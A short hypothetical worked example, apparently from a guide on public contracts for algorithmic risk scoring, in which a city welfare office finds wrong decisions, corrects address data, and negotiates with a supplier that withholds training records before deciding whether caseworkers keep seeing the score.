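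Suppose the welfare office serves a city of 200,000 and signed its seven-year contract in spring 2025. In March 2028 it finds 31 wrong decisions among the 500, most of them caused by out-of-date addresses. It corrects the address data straight away and, under point 8, loses nothing by doing so. But the supplier refuses to hand over its training records before the contract ends in 2032. The office applies for an extension in May 2028 and gets until 2 December 2029. It uses that time to negotiate on the national terms, together with other cities that use the same version. If the supplier agrees to hand over the records, the office keeps its model. If not, caseworkers stop seeing the score on 3 December 2029 and go back to picking claims for checks themselves, while the payments continue.
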